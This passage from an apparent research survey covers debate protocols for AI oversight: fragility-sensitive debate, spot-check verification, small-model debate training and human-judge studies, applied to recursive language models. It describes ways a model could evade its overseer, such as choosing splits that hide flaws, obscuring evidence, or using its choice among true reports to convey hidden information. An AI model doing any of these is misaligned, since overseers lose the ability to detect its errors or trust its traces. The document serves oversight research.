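*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that tests for fragility directly. Alice splits her claim and answers every subclaim. Bob calculates ρ from her answers and the rule for combining them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

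Bob can pick a subclaim without any idea of where the flaw is. If Alice's claim is wrong, the subclaim he picks has at least a 1/ρ chance of being wrong too, so a debate with *d* levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching her. By comparison, checking every leaf would take 970,299 judgements with 99 subclaims at each level. But if only 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, one bad paper reverses the majority, so ρ is 50 and most of the saving disappears.

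This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. So the difficulty with fragile arguments isn't just a weakness of the debate rules tried so far.

The protocol fixes the combining rule in advance but lets Alice choose the splits during the debate. Developers could try a similar compromise in a Recursive Language Model by letting the model choose the parts but requiring a combining rule that tolerates some wrong replies. The rule would have to be explicit, such as a majority vote, because Bob can't calculate ρ if the root model simply reads the replies and writes a conclusion.

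*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the closest result for fixed programs. It studies a single model, with no opponent, that has to convince a checker that it carried out an agreed computation correctly. If the result can't change unless more than a certain fraction of the human judgements or database lookups are wrong, the checker can test a small sample of them. If that fraction is 10% and the result is false, 29 random checks would find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to confirm that the model asked the right questions. Spot checks fail if the result depends on every answer, even though the developer fixed the whole computation beforehand.

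### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried without success to train small Llama models to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages. With the 1-billion-parameter model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support.

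Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. Their experiment can't establish this because the models were too weak and the training too short. The experiment also used shallow trees and no deliberately hidden flaws, so it doesn't show whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

Carro and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and people could question it, their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%). When weaker models judged the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The debaters had three short turns each and didn't split claims recursively, so this experiment didn't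 test hidden errors either.

### How far the analogy with debate goes

Results about debate apply only by analogy to a model that splits its own task. The analogy is weakest where debate depends on an opponent. In an RLM, the same model usually chooses the split, interprets the replies and writes the answer, and no other model is rewarded for finding a flaw. An overseer who reads its trace is in much the same position as people in experiments who took advice from a single model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments of this kind, many human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, those advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary RLM does not have to.

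Another difference is that a debater already has an answer and looks for claims to support it. An RLM usually splits a task to find the answer, so it can't easily fit the parts to a conclusion it hasn't reached. This protection weakens if the model guesses the answer early, as GPT-5 did with the Filipino stew, or if training rewards it for producing a convincing trace.

An RLM also runs all the sub-calls it creates, whereas a debate follows one path through a tree that nobody completes. A wrong reply therefore appears in the trace, and the overseer's difficulty is recognising it. The theorems assume that replies are true or false, but a sub-call may return an accurate summary that leaves out the important part.

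A chosen split can be a problem even when the final answer is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can win while using its choice among acceptable reports to convey something unrelated to the question. A model that chooses its own split can similarly choose which true facts an overseer reads, and in what order.

Developers could bring an RLM closer to debate by giving its trace to a second model and rewarding that model for each flaw that a person confirms. The second model would need access to the same files and about the same ability as the first. It could find mistakes that the first overlooked, but on a fragile split it might be no better than the first at locating the error.
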